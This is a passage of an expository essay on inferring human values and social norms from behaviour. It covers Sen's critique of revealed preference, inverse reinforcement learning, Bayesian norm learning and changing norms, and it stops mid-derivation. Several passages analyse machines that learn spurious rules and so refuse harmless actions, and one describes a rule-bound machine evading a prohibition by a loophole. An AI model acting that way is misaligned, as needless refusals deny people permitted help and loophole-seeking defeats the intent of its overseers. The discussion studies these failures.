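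Studies of real groups could test the proposed benefits more directly. If people learn about enforcement from silly rules, villages that stop enforcing their dress code should also leave thefts unpunished. Groups that face frequent false alarms, perhaps because many members are newcomers, should gain the most from such rules.

A ritual shows commitment only if uncommitted people find it hard to perform, whereas a rule that reveals how well a group enforces its norms helps only if following and enforcing it take little effort. If the longest-lasting groups have a few very demanding rules, that would favour the commitment theory, and if they have many trivial ones, that would favour the enforcement theory. The religious communes that Sosis and Bressler studied fit the first pattern better, but they did not design their study to compare the two theories.

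## Why behaviour under norms does not show what people value

It is hard to tell what people value by watching what they do, because the same behaviour can have different motives. Awá men, for example, spend hours every day making arrows. They may well love it, but they would make the same arrows if they were copying their fathers, avoiding mockery or doing what they thought a man ought to do.

Economists and computer scientists have both developed methods for inferring preferences from behaviour. Older economic models derive a person's choices from her preferences. Revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson proposed in the 1930s, starts from the choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of them, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. If a woman chooses pork when fish is available at the same price, the theory represents her as preferring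 pork, whatever her motive.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its actions. It represents those goals as a reward function, which scores how good each outcome or action is for the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a mistaken reward function may not matter if the aim is only to imitate someone. A machine could copy a pregnant woman's fish-free diet without knowing her reasons. But to choose her meals after she moved to a country with no toxic fish, it would need to know whether she had avoided fish because she disliked the taste, to protect the baby or to please her mother-in-law.

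### Sen's objections to revealed preference

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that moral rules can make people's choices differ from their preferences. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If each acts as though he wanted to stay silent as long as the other did, both end up better off by their real preferences. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices will then attribute to them preferences that neither holds. Similarly, a player who contributes to a common pot because of a norm may end up with 20 tokens when she could have had 25, but this does not show that she prefers 20.

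Sen developed the argument in *Rational Fools* (1977). Peter and Schmid write in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) that it depends on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. You act from sympathy if you help someone because their pain upsets you, and helping makes you feel better too. You act from commitment if you help because you think their pain is wrong, even though you expect to be worse off than if you did nothing. The publisher's description of *Rationality and Commitment* (2007), a collection of essays on Sen's critique, lists following norms as a form of commitment.

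Sen's main complaint, in a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), was that economists use one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her view of what should be done and describe her actual choices. These can all differ for a woman who keeps a taboo she finds pointless.

Norms can also make sensible choices look inconsistent. Suppose a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl because taking it would be rude, but would have taken one if there had been two. Under the usual theory of choice, this is a contradiction, since adding a second apple should not make her prefer the first apple to nothing. Sen used this example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) to argue that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

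An economist could make the guest's choices consistent again by treating taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking one of two, or by adding a term for obeying the norm to the guest's utility function, as the models of internalisation do. But the revised function describes only what the guest will choose, and she may still wish that nobody at the table cared who took the last apple.

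### Different motives for the same choice

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people tend to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. The standard formula is

P(action) ∝ exp(*β* × value of the action)

where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she nearly always chooses the best. With two options, where *v* is the value of eating a fish minus the value of avoiding it, her chance of eating it is 1/(1 + exp(−*βv*)).

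In an invented case, a pregnant woman avoids a taboo fish at shared meals. She may dislike it, believe it would harm the baby, or fear that others will disapprove. The table gives one set of values for each explanation, with *β* equal to 1.

| Explanation | Pleasure of eating | Expected harm | Expected disapproval | Net value of eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes it | −2.95 | 0 | 0 | −2.95 |
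| She believes it harmful | 0.85 | 3.80 | 0 | −2.95 |
| She fears disapproval | 0.85 | 0 | 3.80 | −2.95 |

In every row, her chance of eating the fish at a shared meal is 5 per cent. An observer who initially thought the three explanations equally likely would still think so after watching her refuse it a thousand times.

Other quantities can also offset one another. An expected harm of 3.8 could be a 10 per cent chance of something she counts as 38, or a 38 per cent chance of something she counts as 10. Someone half as reliable, with values twice as large, would behave identically. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, perhaps because he wants anchovies, or perhaps because he wants tuna and has misread the label.

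Even perfect choices in a single situation leave a person's reward function uncertain. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that any behaviour is optimal under a reward function that values everything equally. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that infinitely many reward functions fit whatever a person does in one task. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as adding the same constant to every reward, but it matters whether someone avoids a fish because they dislike it or because they fear their neighbours.

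Seeing her in another situation can help. Suppose she eats the fish when she is alone and believes that nobody will find out. If disapproval no longer counts, the values in the table give her about a 0.05 chance of doing this if she dislikes the fish, 0.05 if she thinks it harmful and 0.7 if she fears disapproval. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observation and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability that she fears disapproval becomes

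0.7 / (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.7) = 0.875

and each of the others falls to 0.0625. If she refuses the fish when alone, the observer learns less. Fear of disapproval drops to about 14 per cent, while dislike and a belief in harm rise to 43 per cent each.

The answer depends on the assumed likelihoods. If she was very hungry and had nothing else to eat, they might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the same meal would raise the probability of fear of disapproval only to 47 per cent. She may also have several motives at once, and choosing between three separate explanations ignores this possibility.

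Omitting a motive can make an observer confidently wrong. Suppose he considers only taste, and expects people who like the fish to refuse it 30 per cent of the time and people who dislike it to refuse it 95 per cent of the time. If he starts with even odds, then after five refusals at shared meals he will be 99.7 per cent sure that the woman dislikes it, even if she loves it and refuses because she is afraid of her aunt. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that being wrong about which options a person had can also lead to catastrophic errors. A norm can cause this mistake too, because it can keep a woman from ever thinking of eating the fish, and an observer may then wrongly conclude that she rejected it.

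De Font-Reaulx suggests that observers should infer why people value things as well as what they value. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, an observer using a simple method may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. An observer who realises she wants to avoid flu can predict what else she will do to avoid it. This works well when people have such reasons, but a woman who keeps a taboo only because it is the custom may have no further goal to infer.

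### Observations that can separate the motives

The mother might also avoid the fish because she has internalised the taboo and thinks eating it is wrong. Observing her in private would not be enough to distinguish this from dislike, but a combination of observations could. The table shows her expected behaviour under each motive alone.

| New situation | Dislikes it | Believes it harms the baby | Fears disapproval | Thinks it wrong |
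|---|---|---|---|---|
| She eats alone | Avoids | Avoids | Eats | Avoids |
| She moves to a town where nobody keeps the taboo | Avoids | Avoids | Eats | Avoids, at least at first |
| Her neighbours stop scolding women who break it | Avoids | Avoids | Eats | Avoids |
| A laboratory shows her that the fish is safe | Avoids | Eats | Avoids | Avoids |
| She stops breastfeeding, so the taboo no longer applies | Avoids | Eats | Eats | Eats |

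On this evidence, dislike is an unlikely explanation for the Fijian taboos, since villagers eat most of the risky species regularly at other times.

Each observation has a weakness. A woman alone in her kitchen may believe that a spirit is watching. People who move away may have cared less about the norm to begin with, and they may adopt new norms when they arrive. A laboratory result might persuade the woman's neighbours as well, and their disapproval would then disappear along with the belief in harm.

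Diplomats in New York provided a real test of how behaviour changes when sanctions do. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking fines because they had immunity. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel reported in 2007 that diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to leave more fines unpaid, while those from some other countries left none. Unpaid fines fell by about 98 per cent when the city began to enforce the rules, so the penalties clearly mattered to most of those who had left fines unpaid. Fear of the city's penalties cannot explain why some diplomats had parked legally before then, although they may have worried about their own governments or their reputations.

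Mathematical work also supports comparing situations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, in one class of problems, observing two agents who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates is enough to identify that function up to a constant. But the result assumes that both agents choose optimally and want the same things, which may not be true of two women from different villages.

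### What Saudi men thought of women working

People can misjudge one another's values as badly as an outside observer might. In 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported an experiment with 500 young married men in Riyadh, who took part in groups of about 30 from the same area. Few married women worked outside the home, and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives did. Anonymously, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

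The researchers then told half of the men, chosen at random, how many in their group had agreed. Every man could choose between a gift card and a service to help his wife look for a job.

| Outcome | Men who were not told | Men who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the job service for their wives | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had been to an interview for such a job | 1% | 6% |

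The share of wives working outside the home rose only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance.

Someone who inferred the men's values from how few of their wives worked would have wrongly concluded that most of the men opposed wives working. The men had apparently made the same inference about one another. On Bicchieri's account, such false beliefs can be enough to keep a norm in place.

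The experiment does not show exactly why the information mattered. Some men may have stopped worrying about disapproval. Others may have taken their neighbours' opinion as evidence that work outside the home was safe or respectable. Agreeing in a survey is also easy, and some men may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, though this would not explain why correcting their beliefs changed what they did. The study measured husbands' opinions, so it does not show how many of their wives wanted to work.

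### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

So far the mother has acted sensibly, given what she wants and believes. But real people have biases, and an observer does not know in advance which of their actions are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how serious this problem is.

They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her rationality and biases. The observer sees only her policy *π*, meaning what she does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the evidence if *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any reward function at all, some planner fits, because a planner could ignore the rewards and produce the observed behaviour anyway. Here are four explanations of a woman who avoids a fish:

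| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always does what is best | Avoiding the fish is good |
| Always does what is worst | Avoiding the fish is bad |
| Ignores rewards and avoids the fish | Nothing matters |
| Usually sensible, but gives in too easily to her aunt | Eating the fish is good, being scolded is bad |

Most people would find the fourth explanation the most believable, or at least prefer it to the second and third. When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the woman's behaviour. The first three explanations contain almost no information beyond that, so they are among the simplest possible. This holds in any programming language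 that can express a few basic operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that reversing both the planner and the reward function in any explanation of behaviour gives another explanation that fits equally well and is about as simple. A woman who tries to get what she wants would behave the same way as a woman who wants the opposite and always tries to defeat her own aims. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether she likes the fish or hates it.

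They conjecture that the believable explanation is more complex than the others, and they support this with informal arguments. For example, the believable explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. But the problem remains even if they are wrong, because simplicity would still not favour the believable explanation over its reverse.

More data would not help either, because the competing explanations can make the same predictions about everything she will ever do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that always make the same predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but a machine that cooks for the woman needs to know which explanation is right, because it should serve the fish under one and not under another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever such a machine does, its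 loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

People constantly guess one another's motives, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observed behaviour alone. An observer could remove the strangest explanations by ruling out the possibility that someone always defeats their own aims.

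Norms make it harder to infer what people value from what they do. When a woman gives up a food because her elders tell her to, one observer may see a bias that keeps her from what she wants, while another may see respect for elders as one of the things she values. The two could agree on what she would do in every situation and still disagree about what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so observers from different cultures may well bring different assumptions.

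### People who are still learning what they like

A newcomer may follow local customs while she is still finding out what suits her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a learner from seeing her actions but not the rewards she receives.

In one version, the researchers assume only that the learner's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. They prove that no method can then guarantee finding out more than which option is her favourite. Someone who always orders the same dish may love it and hate everything else on the menu, or she may like every dish equally.

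In another version, the learner follows the exponential formula, applied to reward estimates that approach the true values over time. How often she chooses an inferior option then shows how much she likes it. Suppose she eats fish at 60 per cent of meals, pork at 30 per cent and eggs at 10 per cent. With *β* equal to 1, the observer takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the three, which gives estimated rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The observer's estimates improve as she learns and as the observer sees more meals.

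Under a taboo on fish, the formula would treat every meal without fish as evidence about her tastes, even if she was only avoiding disapproval. The taboo could also raise the researchers' limit on the size of the error, which is inversely proportional to the probability of the option she chooses least. If the taboo reduced that probability from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the limit would become 20 times as large.

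The method also assumes that the learner eventually knows how good each option is. A woman who has kept a taboo against eating a certain fish all her life may never have tasted it, so she may have no settled opinion of it to discover.

### Cushman's "useful fiction"

People may often follow norms without reasons, but the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) that inventing reasons for such behaviour can be useful even when they are not the real ones.

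People rationalise an action when they work out afterwards which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible. They often then adopt those beliefs and desires. Cushman points out that people also act from instinct, habit and conformity to norms. He considers these influences generally adaptive, because natural selection, experience and cultural evolution have shaped them. An infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct need not believe that heights are dangerous. If she then explains her reaction by supposing that heights are dangerous, she gains a true belief from a false explanation, which Cushman calls a useful fiction.

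Cushman applies the idea to the Fijian taboos. A mother who avoids certain fish only because of the norm might conclude that they must be dangerous. She could then decide not to feed them to her baby or to sick people, though the taboo may not forbid this. She could also reach that conclusion by watching other women avoid the fish and assuming that they know something she doesn't. Cushman compares both inferences to inverse reinforcement learning, since both work backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that would explain it.

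His proposal is compatible with Sen's objections because it uses the mother's behaviour to learn about barracuda rather than about her values. An observer may be right to infer from her avoidance that barracuda is dangerous, even though her own judgement of the danger is not why she avoids it.

If someone infers that a food is dangerous because it is taboo, how often they are right depends on how well the taboos match the dangers. Suppose that 10 foods in 100 are dangerous, and that taboos cover 9 of these but also 18 of the 90 safe ones. Only a third of the forbidden foods are then dangerous, so the inference will usually be mistaken. Avoiding a forbidden food may still be wise if the harm from a dangerous food is much greater than the benefit of a safe one. If the taboos have no connection with danger, the person gains nothing from the inference.

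Cushman acknowledges that cultural selection can produce harmful norms, but he assumes that norms are typically adaptive. That assumption needs evidence, because punishment and conformity can maintain almost any rule. A norm may also benefit someone other than the person who follows it. Suppose a herder keeps off the chiefs' land and explains his behaviour by deciding that chiefs deserve the best grazing. That belief is useful mainly to the chiefs.

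The experiments Cushman describes show that people rationalise, but not that they learn anything true by doing so. In one, researchers tricked participants into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. The supposed choice contained no information about Greece, so they could not have learned anything from it. Cushman can reply that a generally useful habit will sometimes mislead people, especially when an experimenter deceives them.

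Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) raise a different problem in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*. Rationalisation may count the same influence repeatedly. Suppose that custom pushes a woman away from a fish with a strength of 4, and that she has no reasons of her own. She explains her behaviour by adopting a fear of the fish with a strength of 4. Custom still affects her, so the total is now 8, and her fear explains only half of it. If she raises her fear to 8, the total becomes 12. In their example, a man who keeps walking his dog by the road instead of the river ends up terrified of the river. He could avoid this by recognising that part of his reluctance is habit, but then he would no longer be attributing all his behaviour to reasons.

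Stanford and colleagues also cite evidence that people adjust their factual beliefs to fit their moral judgements. In one study, arguments that changed people's moral views of the death penalty also changed how well they thought it deterred crime. In another, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. These participants were not explaining their own actions, so the studies test Cushman's theory only indirectly. But they show that fitting beliefs to norms can make beliefs less accurate.

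Stanford and colleagues suggest that rationalisation is useful mainly because it makes people predictable. A woman whose stated reasons match what she does is easier to cooperate with, even if the reasons are false. On this view, her explanation of a taboo may help others predict what she will eat while revealing little about the fish or her original motive.

People do not always rationalise their customs. The cooks who add ash to maize could have concluded that the ash must be good for them, but they said adding it was only their custom. The Fijian mothers fit Cushman's account better, since most believed that the forbidden fish were bad for the baby, but they may have learned that belief along with the taboo. To test whether rationalising helps, researchers could compare women who say the taboo protects against danger with women who call it custom, and see which group makes better decisions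 about foods the taboo does not cover.

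## Learning the norms themselves, and deciding how far to trust them

A pregnant woman who refuses barracuda may dislike it, fear it or be following a taboo, and watching only her may never reveal the reason. But if forty women who normally eat barracuda refuse it during pregnancy, and neighbours scold another who eats it while pregnant, the taboo is easy to detect. Some researchers therefore propose that machines should learn a community's norms as well as what each person wants.

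### Why norms might be easier to learn than values

In 2019 the AI researcher Rohin Shah distinguished learning what to do from learning what not to do. Ordinary AI research already makes machines better at carrying out tasks, he argued, so the main danger is a capable machine that hasn't learned what not to do. People learn such limits well. Children pick up rules against littering and taking other people's things, while adults struggle to say what their own values are. Even without learning what people ideally want, a machine that kept within these limits might avoid catastrophe and leave people in charge while they worked that out.

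A norm is also easier to learn than a full account of someone's values, because it rules out some actions and leaves open the choice among the rest. Some norms, such as which side of the road to drive on, don't follow from anyone's values, so a machine that knew a driver's values perfectly would still have to learn the local rule.

Rules only weakly restrain a machine that pursues a goal single-mindedly. If it is forbidden to pick apples from a neighbour's tree, it might shake the tree until they fall on its own side of the fence. Shah thought such evasions were very likely if designers fixed the norms in advance, but less of a problem if the norms kept changing as fast as the world did.

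People cope with this because a neighbour will object to the shaking too, even if nobody thought to forbid it. Similarly, no employment contract lists everything a cleaner must not do, but a cleaner knows not to smash the vases because she can predict how others would judge it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued from such cases that a machine needs the same ability to predict a community's reactions, which Hadfield calls normative competence, and that designers cannot supply it by writing a list of norms.

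Abram Demski, another AI researcher, pointed out in 2020 that people's behaviour doesn't define what is correct either. Everyone makes mistakes in their native language, yet children learn from these speakers what counts as a mistake. Demski wanted machines that could treat any feedback as possibly wrong, including feedback about how to interpret feedback.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that preferences are only a proxy for values, norms and reasons. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they mostly judge whether each is a good answer of its kind, rather than report what they want for themselves. The paper recommends aligning a machine with standards for its role that the people affected could agree on.

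In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues define normative behaviour by how others respond to it. Choosing one action over another is normative if a general convention encourages that choice or discourages the alternative. They conjecture that norms reinforce themselves, because each sanction both deters violations and sets a precedent for further sanctions. A newcomer would feel this pressure just from seeing someone else scolded.

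A community's current norms can differ from the ones its members would agree on. A machine that learned its norms from behaviour in Riyadh, for example, would have helped to uphold a restriction on women's work that most of the husbands surveyed there privately rejected.

### Inferring a norm from compliance and sanctions

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models how people infer a norm from a few observations. In its main example, you are in an unfamiliar restaurant with a place to return trays, and you see a diner leave hers on the table. Another diner may then say nothing or ask her to return it.

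Suppose you start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a norm of returning trays exists. If it does, 30 per cent of diners leave their trays anyway, and 40 per cent of onlookers would ask a diner who did so to return the tray. If it does not, the figures are 70 and 5 per cent. With these invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| What you have seen | Chance that the norm exists |
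|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| A diner leaves her tray | 30% |
| She leaves it and an onlooker says nothing | 21% |
| She leaves it and an onlooker asks her to return it | 77% |

One rebuke can be stronger evidence for a norm than a violation is against it, because people seldom rebuke strangers for breaking rules that don't exist. For the same reason, a norm that many people break can still be easy to learn.

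Both diners also have desires. The first may like or dislike tidying up, and the onlooker may simply want a clean room. In the model, each person has their own desires but everyone present shares the same norm, so only evidence about the norm accumulates across people.

To test the model, the researchers asked 200 Americans to judge how likely various norms, desires and actions were in this story and in one about littering. As in the model, people thought a norm was less likely after a violation and more likely again after a rebuke. The version in which norms affect both desires and actions had an average correlation of 0.94 with people's judgements across the two stories. In the tray story, however, a version without any norm did equally well. Before they had seen anything, many participants were already sure that the norms existed, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people can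 infer a norm from compliance alone.

### A learner that considers 68 rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn norms in a similar way. The agents live in a grid world with apple trees and a river. Apples grow back faster when other apples surround them, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent has its own territory and the appearance of a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian". In the main experiment, three experienced agents follow five norms, including rules about taking apples, cleaning the river and paying the cleaner. A newcomer observes them for 300 time steps and learns as follows:

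1. It starts with a list of 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not stepping onto a square that holds an apple on another agent's land. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30 per cent of it is dirty.
2. It gives each rule a 5 per cent chance of being in force.
3. For each rule, it works out how good every available action would be for the agent it is observing if that were the only norm. It then uses the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning to predict what the agent will do.
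4. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to make a rule more probable if the rule predicted that action, and less probable if it did not.
5. It obeys every rule whose probability has reached 95 per cent.

For a single rule, step 4 amounts to

new odds = old odds × P(action if the rule is in force) / P(action if it is not)

An agent is next to an apple on a neighbour's land. As in the experiments, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition costs 1. Ignoring everything else, the agent will take the apple with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73 per cent, if no rule forbids it, and 50 per cent if one does. Each time an agent passes the apple by, the odds that the rule exists are multiplied by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86, and each time one takes it, they are multiplied by 0.50/0.73, or about 0.68.

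| Observations | Chance that the rule is in force |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One agent passes by | 9% |
| Five pass by | 54% |
| Five pass by and one takes the apple | 44% |
| Ten pass by | 96% |

Because the newcomer assumes that everyone has the same norms, it doesn't matter whether one agent passes by ten times or ten agents pass by once each. The newcomer can therefore learn quickly from a group it barely knows.

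The newcomer interprets an untouched apple as a sign of a rule because it already knows that apples are worth 1 to everyone. If some agents disliked apples and the newcomer didn't know this, it could mistake their distaste for a prohibition. The method avoids having to separate norms from tastes by assuming that the learner knows the tastes.

Oldenburg and Tan found that the newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, while earlier systems, which learned norms by trial and error without planning ahead, needed millions. The main exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, to which the newcomer gave an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to catch the cleaner to pay, and the newcomer treated their frequent failures as evidence that the duty did not exist.

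The newcomer also came to believe in many rules that nobody was following. The longer it watched, the more real norms it found, but the share of its accepted rules that were real fell from 47 per cent after a quarter of the time to 32 per cent at the end. By then it had found 83 per cent of the real norms, and it accepted roughly four real norms and nine rules that nobody was following.

Some of these extra rules were harmless duplicates. An agent that cleans whenever the river is at least 30 per cent dirty will also seem to follow a rule to clean when it is 40 per cent dirty. The method judges each rule separately, so it can't tell that one rule explains both. Others arose by accident, because the agents kept the river fairly clean. The newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was very dirty, so it concluded that moving was then forbidden. In a real village, a machine that learned this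 way might refuse to do many things that people wouldn't mind but have had no occasion to do.

In these experiments, agents learned only from whether others kept or broke the rules. The researchers did not include sanctions, though they note that sanctions could provide evidence of a norm as well as a reason to follow it. A rebuke would especially help a newcomer learn the farmer's duty to pay. Farmers' failures to pay misled the newcomer, but if the cleaner complained each time, the newcomer could learn from those failures that the duty existed.

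The researchers also replaced old agents with inexperienced ones. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600. Only two of the six agents had each role, so there were few examples to learn from, and agents often abandoned a duty halfway through because they kept switching between rules they were unsure of and still trying out.

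In another experiment, three agents began with no established norms. They still converged on common rules, many of them useless, including one against moving while facing east. When one agent happened not to do something, the others took this as evidence that it was prohibited. They began to comply, which gave the first agent evidence of the same prohibition. The agents didn't need punishment to make them comply, because they were already disposed to follow any norms they found.

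### Learning how groups weigh their values

A community may agree that safety and comfort both matter but disagree about which matters more. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) propose learning a shared meaning for each value and then grouping people by how much weight they give each one. They tested the method on real choices between train journeys.

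In an invented example, a fast train scores 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for comfort, while a slow one scores 0.3 and 0.9.

| Weights for speed and comfort | Fast train | Slow train | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business travellers: 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.48 | Fast |
| Holidaymakers: 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.72 | Slow |
| Average of the two groups: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Slow |

A system that used the average weights would put business travellers on the wrong train. Giving every traveller separate weights would avoid this but would not show the society's main divisions. The method therefore sorts travellers into a few groups that differ clearly from one another and represent their members accurately.

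The method learns what each value means from people's comparisons of two options on that value alone, such as which journey is more comfortable. It learns the weights from which option they prefer overall. The results are easier to interpret than a single reward function, but someone has to choose the list of values. If a woman avoids a fish out of respect for her elders and the list contains only taste and health, the method will attribute her choice to one of those.

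*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to sequences of actions. The algorithm also learns how each group would act, and collects people's comparisons of new examples of behaviour as it learns. In a simulation of firefighters who weighed professional rules against saving lives at any cost, it correctly predicted about 97 per cent of the agents' overall preferences in new comparisons, against 92 per cent for the 2025 method adapted to this setting.

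A second simulation involved driving, where the values were safety, comfort and reaching the destination. The new algorithm predicted 91 per cent of preferences, against 77 per cent for the adapted 2025 method. It sorted 28 agents, who had 14 different sets of weights among them, into four to six groups. All the simulated agents agreed on what the values meant and combined them by simple weighting, as the algorithm assumes. The results therefore show that the algorithm can recover such a structure, but not that real societies have one.

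| | Learning rules | Learning value systems |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What people do | Which of two options people prefer, overall and for each value |
| Result | A probability for each rule | Shared meanings, and weights for each group |
| What designers supply | Possible rules and what people like | A list of values |
| If people behave differently | Some are breaking a rule, or there is no rule | They belong to groups with different priorities |

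Some Sudanese communities include both families that cut their daughters and families that do not. The two approaches would interpret these communities very differently. A rule learner would try to decide whether the community has a norm of cutting, although it may have no single norm. A value-system learner could represent two groups with different priorities, but if it learned only what families preferred, it would miss any pressure that one group put on the other.

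### What a norm's survival is evidence of

A machine that has learned a norm correctly still has to decide how much weight to give it. The case for deference, which goes back to Burke and Hayek, is that a rule that has lasted may reflect information its critics lack. For example, cooks who added ash to maize couldn't justify the practice, but a critic who left the ash out for that reason would have made people ill.

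A rule's survival is weaker evidence that the rule is useful when useless rules often survive too. Suppose an unfamiliar rule has a 50 per cent chance of being useful, and 90 per cent of useful rules last a century. If only 30 per cent of useless rules last that long, a rule that has lasted a century has a 75 per cent chance of being useful. If punishment and conformity keep 80 per cent of useless rules in place for a century, that chance is only 53 per cent.

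Deference is therefore most reasonable when a bad version of the rule would have harmed the people who followed it, in ways that affected whom others copied, and when conditions have not changed much since. The Fijian taboos fit these conditions fairly well. Deference is less reasonable when a rule is heavily enforced or when its harm falls on people who have no say in it. Footbinding, for example, lasted a thousand years, but its long survival should not count as additional evidence in its favour.

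Philosophers have drawn a more sceptical conclusion from the same evolutionary history. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped people's basic moral attitudes according to what helped their ancestors reproduce, so if moral truths exist independently of those attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the attitudes to match them. In 2011 Guy Kahane set out the general form of such debunking arguments, which is that if a process would have given people a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence for it. The same argument can be made about cultural selection, which favours norms that spread, whether or not they are good.

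The two arguments mostly concern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. A case for deference concerns what a rule does, while a debunking argument concerns whether people's conviction that the rule is right is evidence that it is. For example, Turkana norms of war may well help the Turkana win cattle and defend their herds. If groups with such norms prospered for that reason, this would explain why raiding outsiders seems acceptable to the Turkana, without giving anyone else a reason to accept it.

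Debunking arguments are weak against claims that a custom is useful, since selection can favour a custom because it keeps people healthy. An evolutionary origin also cannot by itself discredit a moral belief. Someone who condemns footbinding because it hurts girls relies on the judgement that pain is bad, which has an evolutionary history too, and few people would give up that judgement on learning this. A debunking argument is stronger when the history also shows that someone gained from the belief at other people's expense. For example, a herder's belief that chiefs deserve the best land is poor evidence that they do if the chiefs have punished everyone who doubted it.

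A machine can follow a norm without assuming that the belief behind it is true. If it cooks for a Fijian family, it can leave shark out of a pregnant woman's meals, since this does little harm and may protect her baby. It need not conclude that shark is always dangerous, and if someone measures the toxins, it should tell her the result. The case for following a rule is weaker when doing so causes serious harm, as it would if a family asked for help arranging genital cutting for a daughter.

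Machines could also weaken the evidence for deferring to norms. In Oldenburg and Tan's experiment with three beginners, agents ended up following useless rules because each took the others' compliance as a sign that a rule existed. If many machines learn norms by watching people and one another, widespread compliance will be weaker evidence of what people have found worth keeping. An observer would need to know how much of the compliance came from people, and whether those people had been copying the machines.

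### When norms change

A learned norm can also go out of date. In the apple example, suppose a learner has watched agents walk past the neighbour's apples without taking any 100 times. The community then drops the rule, and everyone starts taking them. The learner will keep believing the rule holds until it has seen about 148 apples taken, because it assumes that whether the rule holds never changes and that old observations count as much as new ones. Giving less weight to old observations would help, but the learner would then be quicker to forget rules that people rarely have occasion to follow.

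Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine a related danger, that a personal assistant could hold its user to the values she used to have. Their model follows three quantities, which one can picture as positions on a line: the user's values *V*, the assistant's profile of her values *M*, and the values *E* that would serve her best in current conditions. The user moves towards *E* as she learns from experience, and towards *M* as the assistant influences her. The assistant updates its profile by moving towards *V*. In the simplest version,

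rate of change of *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

rate of change of *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

where *α* is the assistant's influence, *w* is how fast the user learns from experience and *λ* is how fast the profile updates.

Suppose *E* moves at a constant speed *v*. In the long run *V* and *M* move at that speed too, but behind it. The second equation then gives *V* − *M* = *v*/*λ*, so the profile is always somewhat out of date. Substituting this into the first equation gives the distance between the user and the values that would suit her:

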